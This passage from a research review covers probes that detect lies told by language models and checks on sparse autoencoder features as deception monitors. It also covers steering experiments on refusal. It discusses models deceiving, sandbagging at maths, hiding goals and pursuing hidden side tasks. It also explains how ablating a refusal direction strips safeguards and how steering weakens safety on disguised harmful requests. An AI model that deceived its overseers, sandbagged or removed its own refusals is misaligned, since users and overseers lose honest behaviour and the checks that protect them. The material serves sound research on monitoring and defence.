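Here w_A is the direction learned from the training data, w_B is the direction learned from the test data, and Σ describes how the test activations vary together. The measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary angle between the directions explained 56%. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. As expected, a probe transfers well when its scores closely follow those of a probe fitted to the new data. A developer cannot compute the measure in advance, because it requires labelled examples of the new lies, which she does not have.

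Assistant training may make the directions less similar. In Llama 70B, probes for truth in the other domains had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this training and 0.62 after it.

Transfer can also work better one way than the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with spontaneous lies, which it told because the scenario gave it a reason. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, while probes trained on the instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on the spontaneous ones. The two deception directions were about 60° apart, much closer than unrelated directions would be, so the two kinds of lie probably share part of their representation.

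The asymmetry matters because most training sets use instructed lies, which are easy to produce and label. One explanation Luikham offers is that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects blatant lies. Another is that the two kinds of lies were labelled differently. The instructions determined the labels on instructed lies, while a language model judged the spontaneous replies by their content. A probe trained on instructed lies can succeed by detecting the instruction, which is absent when a model lies spontaneously.

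A change of topic is a much easier test than a change of writing style, as in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, because a new style also changes the form of the text. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on a small Qwen model transferred perfectly between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. As the paper points out, the probe may have recognised the game rather than the lies.

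### Training on many more falsehoods

The strongest evidence for a general detector comes from *Telling FIBS*, which aimed to detect statements that the model believes to be false. It used far more data than the other work. Its collection contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and it used up to 152,980 of them for training.

For the training data, the researchers mostly used replies that contradict something established earlier in the conversation, so that they didn't have to work out what a particular model believes. In about three quarters of the transcripts, they took an existing exchange and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" followed by yes or no. A "yes" after a lie is false, and so is a "no" after an honest answer. The four combinations prevent a probe from succeeding by learning that "no" is always honest or that an earlier lie always makes the final answer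 false.

The researchers balanced the two labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. Using another language model's judgement as the standard, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. That is far below the error rates in the older lie datasets, but the estimate leaves out any errors that the judge shares with the labels.

Researchers trained probes on nine models and tested the probes on software agents. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a hidden task that the user hadn't requested. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", filled in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, as role-play might, cancels out, which could remove much of the problem with fixed thresholds.

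The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The best monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their private reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the actions from the start of the hidden task than a text monitor based on the large model Kimi K3.

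The researchers set each detector's threshold using the harmless actions in the test itself, which guaranteed a 1% false alarm rate. This is fair for comparing detectors, since the text monitors got the same treatment, but it doesn't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would keep false alarms at 1% in a new environment. In the second set of environments, where the agents' tasks were long, a general question caused too many false alarms. The researchers instead asked specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, so even a general probe worked better when they knew roughly what to look for.

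Detection kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. Two of the four probe types were more complex than linear probes and combined information from several layers and tokens. These two reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Kimi K3, compared with 0.89 for the linear probes, but all four types performed similarly on most of the other larger models.

The probes also detected some lies that nobody could identify from the text. The researchers asked eight models, each trained to have a hidden goal, whether they had a particular goal, and tested how well the probes separated false denials of a model's own goal from true denials of other goals. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Seven of these models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose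 own probes had done much worse.

These cases were easier than a random sample, because the researchers kept only lies that were recognisable from the model's written reasoning, and then hid that reasoning from the probe. A simpler method, which compared how likely the model was to answer yes or no to the follow-up question, did about as well as the best type of probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

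### Keeping only what transfers

A developer may be able to improve transfer without new examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) started with probes trained on role-play on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.706 on a test about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. On the same model, the role-play probe described earlier had an AUROC of 0.157 on sandbagging, which means it usually scored sandbagging responses lower than non-sandbagging ones. The two experiments used different layers, so transfer results may depend heavily on such choices.

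Yoo and Skapars split the training activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and looked for a smaller set on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer well. When they chose the components using labelled examples from the new situation, but still trained the probe only on role-play, about 15 components were enough to reach 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging. These scores are upper bounds, as are those of Natarajan's matched probes.

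They then tried to choose components without those labels. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to matter in other situations. The 19 components with the best ratings gave an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading, which closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 25%.

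Choosing components by their weight in the original probe did not improve transfer, and the components it weighted most heavily tended to represent surface features of the role-play examples. This is consistent with the probe having mixed a useful signal with proxies. The experiment also shows that unproven descriptions of components can be useful, as long as someone tests the resulting probe on new data. But it covers only one model and one training set, and the small gain on sandbagging suggests that a language model can't reliably guess which components will transfer.

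### What explains the disagreement

**Model size** explains part of the variation in probe performance. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did much worse on the smallest model of each family. Cooney and colleagues also found, across 31 models, that detection of instructed lies improved with the models' general ability. But probes can still transfer poorly on a large model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' success, the near-chance results on sycophantic lies and the reversed AUROC of 0.12 all come from Llama 3.3 70B.

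Wrong labels can lower the highest score a probe can reach, and they probably do so for the dangerous multiple-choice questions. But only systematic errors could reverse a ranking, and labelling every reply by its instruction is one way to introduce them.

**The training data** matter more. In *Telling FIBS*, every training set smaller than the full one drew equally from each source, and the probes still improved with more examples, even though the variety stayed the same. Variety matters too, but mixing different kinds of lies isn't always enough. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a mixture of invented claims, omissions and exaggerations was never the best training set. Ying and colleagues' mixture did much better, but it included examples from every domain in the test.

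**The definition of deception** can determine whether the same probe scores well or badly. Suppose a user tells a model to pretend to be dishonest, and it replies with a true statement. Ying and colleagues count this as a lie because the user expected something false. *Telling FIBS* does not count it as a lie if the model believes the statement. Natarajan and colleagues' training data would label the reply deceptive whether it was true or false, because of the instruction. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe using their definition and tested it on ordinary true and false statements, its AUROC was 0.28. If the training labels had marked the false statements as lies instead, the probe's direction would have been reversed and its AUROC would have been 0.72.

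The definition of deception and the probes' training data therefore seem to explain more of the disagreement than model size or random labelling errors. Knowingly false statements may be similar enough for one well-trained probe to catch many of them, including some in situations far from its training data. Detecting when a model misleads people with true statements may still require a separate probe.

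## Checks on the descriptions given to sparse autoencoder features

A developer without trustworthy examples of deception could monitor the SAE features whose descriptions mention deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that, in SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, features automatically labelled as related to deception were seldom active while the models told strategic lies. A monitor built on those features would have missed most of the lies. In a scenario about insider trading, the SAEs' features taken together, without their labels, differed between honest and deceptive behaviour, so the SAEs had kept some relevant information that searching the descriptions did not find.

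### What the scores test

Kim and colleagues used the usual automatic procedure to describe 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. A language model described each feature from 20 excerpts that activated it, and two other models wrote alternative descriptions.

Three tests then scored every description. In the first, a scoring model used the description to tell excerpts that activated the feature from excerpts that did not. In the second, it judged whether the marked tokens in an excerpt were the ones that activated the feature. The third measured how close the description was in meaning to the active and inactive excerpts, without using a scoring model.

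These tests can catch a description that is too narrow, because the scoring model will reject many excerpts on which the feature is active.

The test usually fails to detect that a description is too broad. If a feature described as "deception" responds only to fictional liars, the scoring model will correctly accept the excerpts that activate it. The description would lose points only if the inactive excerpts, which are random texts, included some other form of deception. If one random text in 200 contains such deception, a test with 20 inactive excerpts has only about a 10% chance of including any.

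The choice of active excerpts also matters, because a description based only on a feature's strongest activations gives little information about the weak ones. Kim and colleagues took five excerpts from each quarter of the feature's range of activation strengths. In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list weak activations without a clear meaning among the known flaws of SAEs.

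For example, suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts. The 100 texts with the strongest activations are all deceptive, but only 90 of the other 900 are. A monitor that flags every text where the feature is active raises 810 false alarms. Raising the threshold to flag only the top 100 removes the false alarms but misses 90 of the 190 deceptive texts that activate the feature.

Some descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer who used it to find mentions of scientists would get false alarms from mentions of Italian places such as Florence. Another feature, supposedly about statistical data and measurements, was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC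 of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end in a full stop.

### Similar texts on which a feature is silent

To measure how often a feature misses texts it should respond to, researchers need texts that were selected without using the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short excerpts that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

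They gave GPT-4.1-mini the excerpts but not the feature's description. When they tried adding descriptions, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Omitting the description also rules out a bad description as the cause of low sensitivity.

In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity, meaning they were usually active on new texts similar to those that had activated them before. But among 1,347 features with an automatic description score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. A good description score therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will be active on similar texts.

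Human judges compared 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real excerpts, to check whether the texts had failed because they weren't similar enough. The judges rated 79% of the texts "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of the real activating excerpts mixed in as a control. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated".

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Developers often want larger SAEs for their more specific features, but those features may miss more cases. The true averages could be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens, and features that often stopped responding once the excerpts were shortened. In the largest SAEs, these rules removed 79% of the features. A feature for a rare kind of deception,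 or for deception that only shows over a long conversation, might well be among those removed.

A feature with a sensitivity of 1 may still fail to activate on some of what its description covers. If all 15 excerpts are about fictional liars, the new texts will be too, and the test will not show whether the feature activates on text about lying chatbots.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case of this with a feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms. On English text, it detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the test texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase. New texts modelled on English excerpts would probably not have exposed the problem.

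### Rewording a text

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases to study TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the k highest. A feature can therefore become inactive because other features now score higher, even if its own score has barely changed. In one example with k = 128, a feature ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase, so it was no longer active.

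They trained SAEs of three widths, with three values of k, on the small model GPT-2. The table shows how often rare features (those active in 0.5% to 5% of cases) stayed active after paraphrasing.

| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of features kept: 32, 64, 128 | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Total number of features: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

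Keeping more features made rare ones less reliable, while the width of the SAE made little difference. Features active in at least half of all cases almost always survived paraphrasing. An activation's distance from the cut-off was a good predictor of whether it would survive. Of the closest activations, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of the furthest.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite. At a given width, SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity. The two results may be compatible. Keeping more features lowers the cut-off, so strong activations are less likely to fall below it, and Tian and colleagues based their new texts mostly on strong activations. But a lower cut-off also admits weak activations, which a paraphrase can easily remove, and Huang and colleagues counted those as well.

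The "rare" group also changes with k. When the SAE keeps four times as many features, the average feature can be active up to four times as often, so some features that were too rare for the group now enter it. Following the same features on the same texts while changing only the cut-off would show how much each explanation contributes.

Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens, so their percentages may not apply to a monitor that processes each token separately. Training the SAE to keep its active features ranked above competing ones on paraphrases raised the survival rate of rare features from 46.7% to 55.5% on new texts. The same training raised the rate by 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and did not raise it on Gemma 2 9B.

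### Cases taken over by another feature

A feature can also fail to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it absorption. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a mathematics feature does not activate on algebra because a separate algebra feature does.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the model represents mathematics by a direction m and algebra by a direction a, both of length one and at right angles. A text about algebra has the activation m + a. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

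- It can activate a mathematics feature and an algebra feature, each with strength 1. The strengths add up to 2.
- It can activate a single feature that points halfway between m and a, with strength √2. The total is then only 1.41.

When an SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly with either two features or one, using one has a lower sparsity penalty, so training pushes the SAE towards using one. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but it limits how many features can be active, so using one instead of two leaves room for another.

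Similarly, a general "deception" feature may not activate when a feature for lies about money does. A developer who monitors only the general feature would then miss a chatbot's lie about an insurance payout. She couldn't discover this gap from the excerpts that activate the general feature most strongly, because they include only cases where it is active. She could monitor both features, but she would first have to find the one for lies about money.

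A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because it reads the activation before the SAE splits it into features. Projecting m + a onto m gives 1, the same score as for a text about any other kind of mathematics.

Newer SAE designs, such as Matryoshka SAEs, seem to reduce absorption. But Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also declines as they get larger.

### A second look by experts

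Kim and colleagues asked three researchers to sort all 16,384 features into five categories, using DECODE, a tool that shows each feature's excerpts, descriptions and scores. The category definitions suggest what error each fault would cause in a monitor.

| Category | Fault | Likely error | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Well-Explained | None found | – | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
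| Noisy Activation | The excerpts have no clear pattern in common | False alarms | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Missed Context | The description omits a shared topic, field or tone | Misses | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Missed Syntax | The description omits a surface pattern, such as part of a word | Both | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Misses | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

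The "deception" feature that responds only to fiction would belong under Missed Context. A real example of Incoherent Splitting was a feature for words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", that did not activate on "state" because another feature covered that word. Each description looked accurate on its own, and the expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two features.

The close agreement on Well-Explained and Noisy Activation gives limited reassurance, because each expert assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand and a classifier trained on their decisions labelled the rest. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against labels from one of the researchers, who had consulted a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts' own labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifiers' labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29.

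The experts put 18% to 24% of the features they labelled by hand under Noisy Activation, while the classifiers put the share at nearly half. Neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole SAE, because the tool selected the features the experts saw and often selected difficult ones. Hand-labelling about 300 randomly chosen features would estimate the share to within roughly six percentage points, not counting errors in the experts' judgement.

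The study gives good reason to distrust automatic scores. One procedure sorted features by fixed cut-offs on these scores and on the similarity between features. It identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as Well-Explained. Its cut-off for a good description was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter cut-off might work better.

But descriptions can mislead people too. One expert read that a feature was about something "missing", found few matching excerpts and rejected the description. Later the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The two experts who studied the excerpts before reading the descriptions did not have this problem.

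### Choosing features by their descriptions

Imperfect descriptions could still help a developer remove proxies from a monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks where SAE-based probes did badly on new kinds of text. Each probe used the eight features that differed most between the classes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to mark down any that seemed unlikely to matter on the new text. The researchers then trained new probes on only the top-ranked features.

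Using one feature instead of eight raised the AUROC on new data by 0.024 for recognising "living room" in French translations, and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. The third task was to tell whether a historical figure was a politician, after a change to the names. The main text says the AUROC "increases" by 0.077 after this pruning, but it also says the task needs all eight features, and the appendix lists it as a failure. The change was almost certainly a decrease, and if so, the average change over the three tasks is about zero.

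The gain on "living room" is also small and may be partly due to chance, since the test had only 300 texts. The feature that o1 ranked last for this task, described as being about laboratory equipment, did slightly better than the living-room feature on the French texts (AUROC 0.648 against 0.640). Yoo and Skapars had more success using descriptions to choose among components of a deception probe, but their gains were also uneven. Descriptions seem useful for suggesting which features to try, as long as the developer tests the resulting probe on new data.

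SAE features can also help find faults in a dataset. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to discover that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended with a bracket, and then removed these differences from the data. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the full-stop problem in the ChatGPT dataset without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at which tokens scored highest.

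### SAE-based monitors and ordinary probes

A developer can avoid descriptions by using labelled examples to choose the features. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, did this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text, selected the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes, and fitted logistic regression to them. With enough training data, this method beat an ordinary probe on the last token at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. It did worse at judging the sentiment of film reviews when training data were scarce.

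Part of the SAE-based probes' advantage probably came from reading the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE-based probes had the highest AUROC on only 2.2% of datasets when every probe read just the last token. Letting the SAE-based probe read all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they added to the comparison an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to emphasise. Tillman and Mossing tried taking the highest value of each raw activation across the text, which worked poorly, but they did not test a probe that learns which tokens to emphasise.

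They also trained monitors for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages, and ran the same kind of test for a change between single messages and longer conversations. Compared with ordinary probes that were equally accurate on familiar data, the SAE-based monitors did worse in two of these four tests. The gap appeared mainly when the language changed, which would make sense if many features, like the one for living rooms, respond mainly to English. Another method added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and probed the model's activations after the question. It did at least as well as an ordinary probe in all four tests but required extra computation.

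Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for SAEs in detecting harmful intent on Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and hard negatives, such as a request only to count the words in a harmful-looking text. The test on new data used different jailbreaks and hard negatives, as well as requests from other sources, including AdvBench.

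Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new data. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAE further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt by the SAE, and this probe did worse on the new data too. Absorption alone can't explain that result, because it moves information between features without removing it from the rebuilt activation. The SAE must also have lost or distorted information about harmful intent.

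Ordinary probes did far better here than in *False Sense of Security*, where Wang and colleagues also used Alpaca as harmless training data and their probes missed most of AdvBench. One likely reason is that the Google DeepMind team removed the formatting differences and included hard negatives. Another is that they usually took the highest score over all tokens, while Wang and colleagues read only the last one. The team acknowledges that the cleaned data may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because they found the formatting differences through SAE features, and removing those differences also helped the ordinary probes.

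### When a description decides what to change

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a language model's reading of SAE features to edit training data. They worked with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each feature, they calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

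where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activations on the preferred and rejected responses, and C is a constant that prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then read excerpts for the features with the largest positive or negative values, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 32 features with the top rating determined how strongly each pair of responses seemed to favour safe behaviour.

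Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 5% of pairs that most favoured safety lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat stayed high. Swapping a random 5% gave a safety score of 92.8, so the selected features identified pairs that mattered for safety.

Removing the pairs that favoured safety least had a much smaller benefit. Removing 4% worked best, raising the safety score by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one. Other removal rates raised it by about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The smaller model's score varied between 91.2 and 93.0 when random pairs were removed, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

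Human raters gave more than 80% of 500 random features the same rating as GPT-4o. But the raters and GPT-4o judged the same excerpts, so their agreement doesn't show how the features behave on other texts. It is also unclear how much the ratings contributed, since the features had already passed a filter based on the preferred and rejected responses. A simple comparison would be to use the 32 features with the most extreme values of s, whatever their rating.

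GPT-4o described the feature with the most extreme value of s as responding to content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its s was +0.59, meaning its total activation was more than 3.8 times as high on the preferred responses as on the rejected ones. The feature may respond to naming a harm, which refusals often do. Shi and colleagues took the sign from the data, so they counted the feature in favour of safety. A developer who trusted the description and penalised responses that activated the feature would have discouraged the safer answers.

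## Steering experiments and their unintended effects

If a monitor uses a mislabelled direction, people can discover the mistake by reviewing its alarms. Steering with the same direction changes the model's replies immediately, often without anyone checking them. Much of the evidence on side effects concerns refusal, because developers want a model to decline harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that sound similar.

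### Adding, removing and fixing a direction

Adding αr to an activation x, where r is a direction of length one, raises the projection x · r by α, and removing r makes the projection zero. A developer can also fix the projection at a chosen value c, whatever it was before:

x′ = x + (c − x · r)r

Suppose harmless requests have a projection of 2 on a "refusal" direction and harmful ones a projection of 8. Adding 5 moves them to 7 and 13, so the harmless requests end up almost where the harmful ones started. Fixing the projection at 8 gives both kinds the same value, so later layers can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. Removing the direction also gives both kinds the same value, but that value is 0, which is lower than even the harmless requests' usual 2.

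Holding an SAE feature at strength c works similarly. If the feature's current strength is f and its direction is d, the activation x becomes x′ = x + (c − f)d.

### From one refusal direction to several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction made chat models stop refusing many harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. People soon used this technique to remove refusals from openly available models.

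*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) describes two findings from 2025 that complicated this account. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness and the decision to refuse it separately, and at different tokens.

The second finding casts doubt on the name "refusal direction". The usual recipe compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Joad and colleagues also compared refused with answered requests separately among harmless requests and among harmful ones. The resulting directions were about 84° from the usual one for harmless requests and about 62° for harmful ones. A check against a second dataset gave smaller angles, about 67° and 47°. The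 usual direction therefore seems to mix refusal with harmfulness, although adding it does make models refuse.

### Eleven directions with much the same effect

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of request that models tend to decline. Some of these requests were harmful, such as those asking for help with a crime. Others were incomplete, or treated the model as if it had a body. Directions from different samples of the same kind were nearly identical, while those from different kinds were typically 53° to 66° apart.

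Gemma 2 9B was steered along each direction and tested on 100 requests it should refuse and 100 it should answer. It was also steered with the average direction of ten SAE features for each kind of request. The table gives averages over the eleven directions.

| Direction from | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference between means | 10 | 94% | 23% |
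| | 30 | 96% | 55% |
| | 60 | 99% | 86% |
| | 100 | 100% | 97% |
| SAE features | 10 | 62% | 49% |
| | 30 | 75% | 60% |
| | 60 | 95% | 91% |

According to the paper, the unsteered model refuses half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. The SAE figures fit this, but the first row of the table does not, because adding a refusal direction is unlikely to halve the refusals of harmless requests. The upper half of the table may come from a different mix of requests. Its trend is still clear, and the SAE results show the same trade-off. At strength 30, the model refused 25 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 10 points more of the harmless ones. At strength 60, the increases were 45 and 41 points.

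The directions did change the wording of the refusals. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, the model steered along the "incomplete request" direction replied that it couldn't understand the question. When steered along the direction from requests that treat the model as human, it answered that it is an AI and can't act in the real world. At full strength, this second direction made the model refuse nearly everything, although a developer might expect it to affect only requests that treat the model as human.

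Removing a direction had much less effect than adding one. Removing one of the eleven directions stopped between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction built from all eleven kinds stopped 81%. This makes sense if several signals can each trigger a refusal, since the others remain when one is removed. The paper also reports that removing the general safety direction makes safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with this test, where removing it stopped 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

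The directions may have similar effects because they share many SAE features. Of the 1,000 features that best separated refused from answered requests, nearly 900 were the same for all eleven kinds. Some of this overlap is expected because ten of the eleven comparisons used the same pool of harmless requests. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) similarly found that refusal vectors made with three different methods worked through largely the same parts of the model.

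The shared features were also hard to name. When given examples from all the datasets, GPT-4 described one feature as being about missing inputs and external content. When given only requests about crime, it labelled the same feature "Malware and doxxing requests", and when given only unsupported requests, it produced a label about translating or transcribing attached media. A developer who had seen only the malware label might turn the feature down to make the model less cautious about security questions, and unintentionally change how it handles missing attachments.

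### Two styles of refusal

Khindkar and Povarova studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. The model refuses harmful requests with warnings about danger, and it refuses questions about its own instructions with phrases such as "as a language model". For each kind, they set the 250 most associated SAE features to zero. Zeroing the "harmful request" features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model's instructions at 100%. Zeroing the other set reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 95%.

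The fall to 35% is partly an artefact of counting phrases. The steering mostly changed how the model avoided answering. When a language model judged the replies to questions about the steered model's instructions, formal refusals had fallen from 65% to 40%, while evasive answers had risen from 35% to 50%. After steering, only 10% of the replies neither refused nor evaded the question.

The researchers also held each set of features at the strength it usually has for its own kind of request, and asked the model 50 harmless questions. It refused 8 with the "harmful request" features and 7 with the others. When asked about learning Spanish, the model called language learning "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor" with the first set, and with the second said that as a large language model it couldn't personally learn anything. Activating these features makes the model write as though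 it had received a harmful request, so they do more than register one.

Three random sets of features produced no refusals in 150 attempts, so the effect depends on which features the researchers chose. But this control doesn't show that random steering is harmless. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature cut refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe requests. A developer who tested such a feature only on harmless questions would see no refusals and might conclude that steering with it had no effect.

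Khindkar and Povarova also took the difference between the average activations on harmful and neutral requests and added it to the model's activations while it answered questions about its own instructions. The model still refused at least 80% of the questions, but words about harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding a random direction of the same size gave at most 2.2. The reverse experiment had a much weaker effect. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had ten test questions, but the wording changed in all ten replies at the highest strength.

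### Safe on ordinary requests, weaker on unusual ones

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of steering models away from this over-refusal. To preserve proper refusals, four of the methods learned from examples that included harmful requests paired with refusals, and the fifth made its steering direction perpendicular to a direction for proper refusal.

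The table shows each model's score before steering, with the range of changes across the five methods in brackets. The safety scores come from a model trained to recognise harmful content. The disguised requests are harmful requests with text added to get past the tested model's safeguards.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety on ordinary harmful requests | Safety on disguised harmful requests |
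|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.97 (−0.10 to +0.01) | 0.55 (−0.30 to −0.19) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 (+0.04 to +0.10) | 0.88 (−0.03 to +0.05) | 0.60 (−0.18 to −0.05) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 (+0.16 to +0.32) | 0.95 (−0.08 to +0.01) | 0.92 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 (+0.09 to +0.18) | 0.92 (+0.04) | 0.60 (−0.16 to −0.10) |

The models' general knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly stayed about the same. A developer who tested only these abilities and the responses to ordinary harmful requests would probably have approved most of the methods, even though every method made the models less safe on disguised harmful requests.

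Goyal and Daumé suggest that disguised harmful requests have activations close to those of harmless ones, so steering a model towards answering harmless requests also affects how it responds to the disguised ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the activations' dimensions.

A simpler explanation for part of the loss may be that more of the disguised requests were already close to the threshold for refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold, and the scores for ordinary and disguised harmful requests follow bell curves with the same spread. If the model refuses 97% of ordinary harmful requests and 55% of disguised ones, the average ordinary request is 1.88 standard deviations above the threshold and the average disguised one only 0.13. Lowering every score by half a standard deviation reduces the refusal rates to 92% and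 35%, a drop about four times as large for disguised requests. This explanation roughly fits the two Llama models but not Gemma, whose safety on ordinary harmful requests rose slightly while its safety on disguised ones fell.

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over memorized knowledge. The models used relevant text more faithfully and still answered well when there was no text, but irrelevant or misleading text misled them more often.

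### Vectors meant for other traits

Steering can also affect refusal when the developer is trying to change something else. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, applied vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, both undisguised and disguised in two simple ways.

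When requests were not disguised, steering typically changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With disguised requests, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. The names of the traits were a poor guide to these effects. A sycophantic model might plausibly comply more often, but it's hard to see from the name why a vector for coordinating with other AIs made models safer.

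The angle between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect on safety much better. Unsafe answers became more common with vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction and rarer with vectors that pointed partly along it. Under one of the disguises, this overlap explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. The Qwen models also refused harmless requests less often with a vector opposed to the refusal direction, and much more often with one aligned with it.

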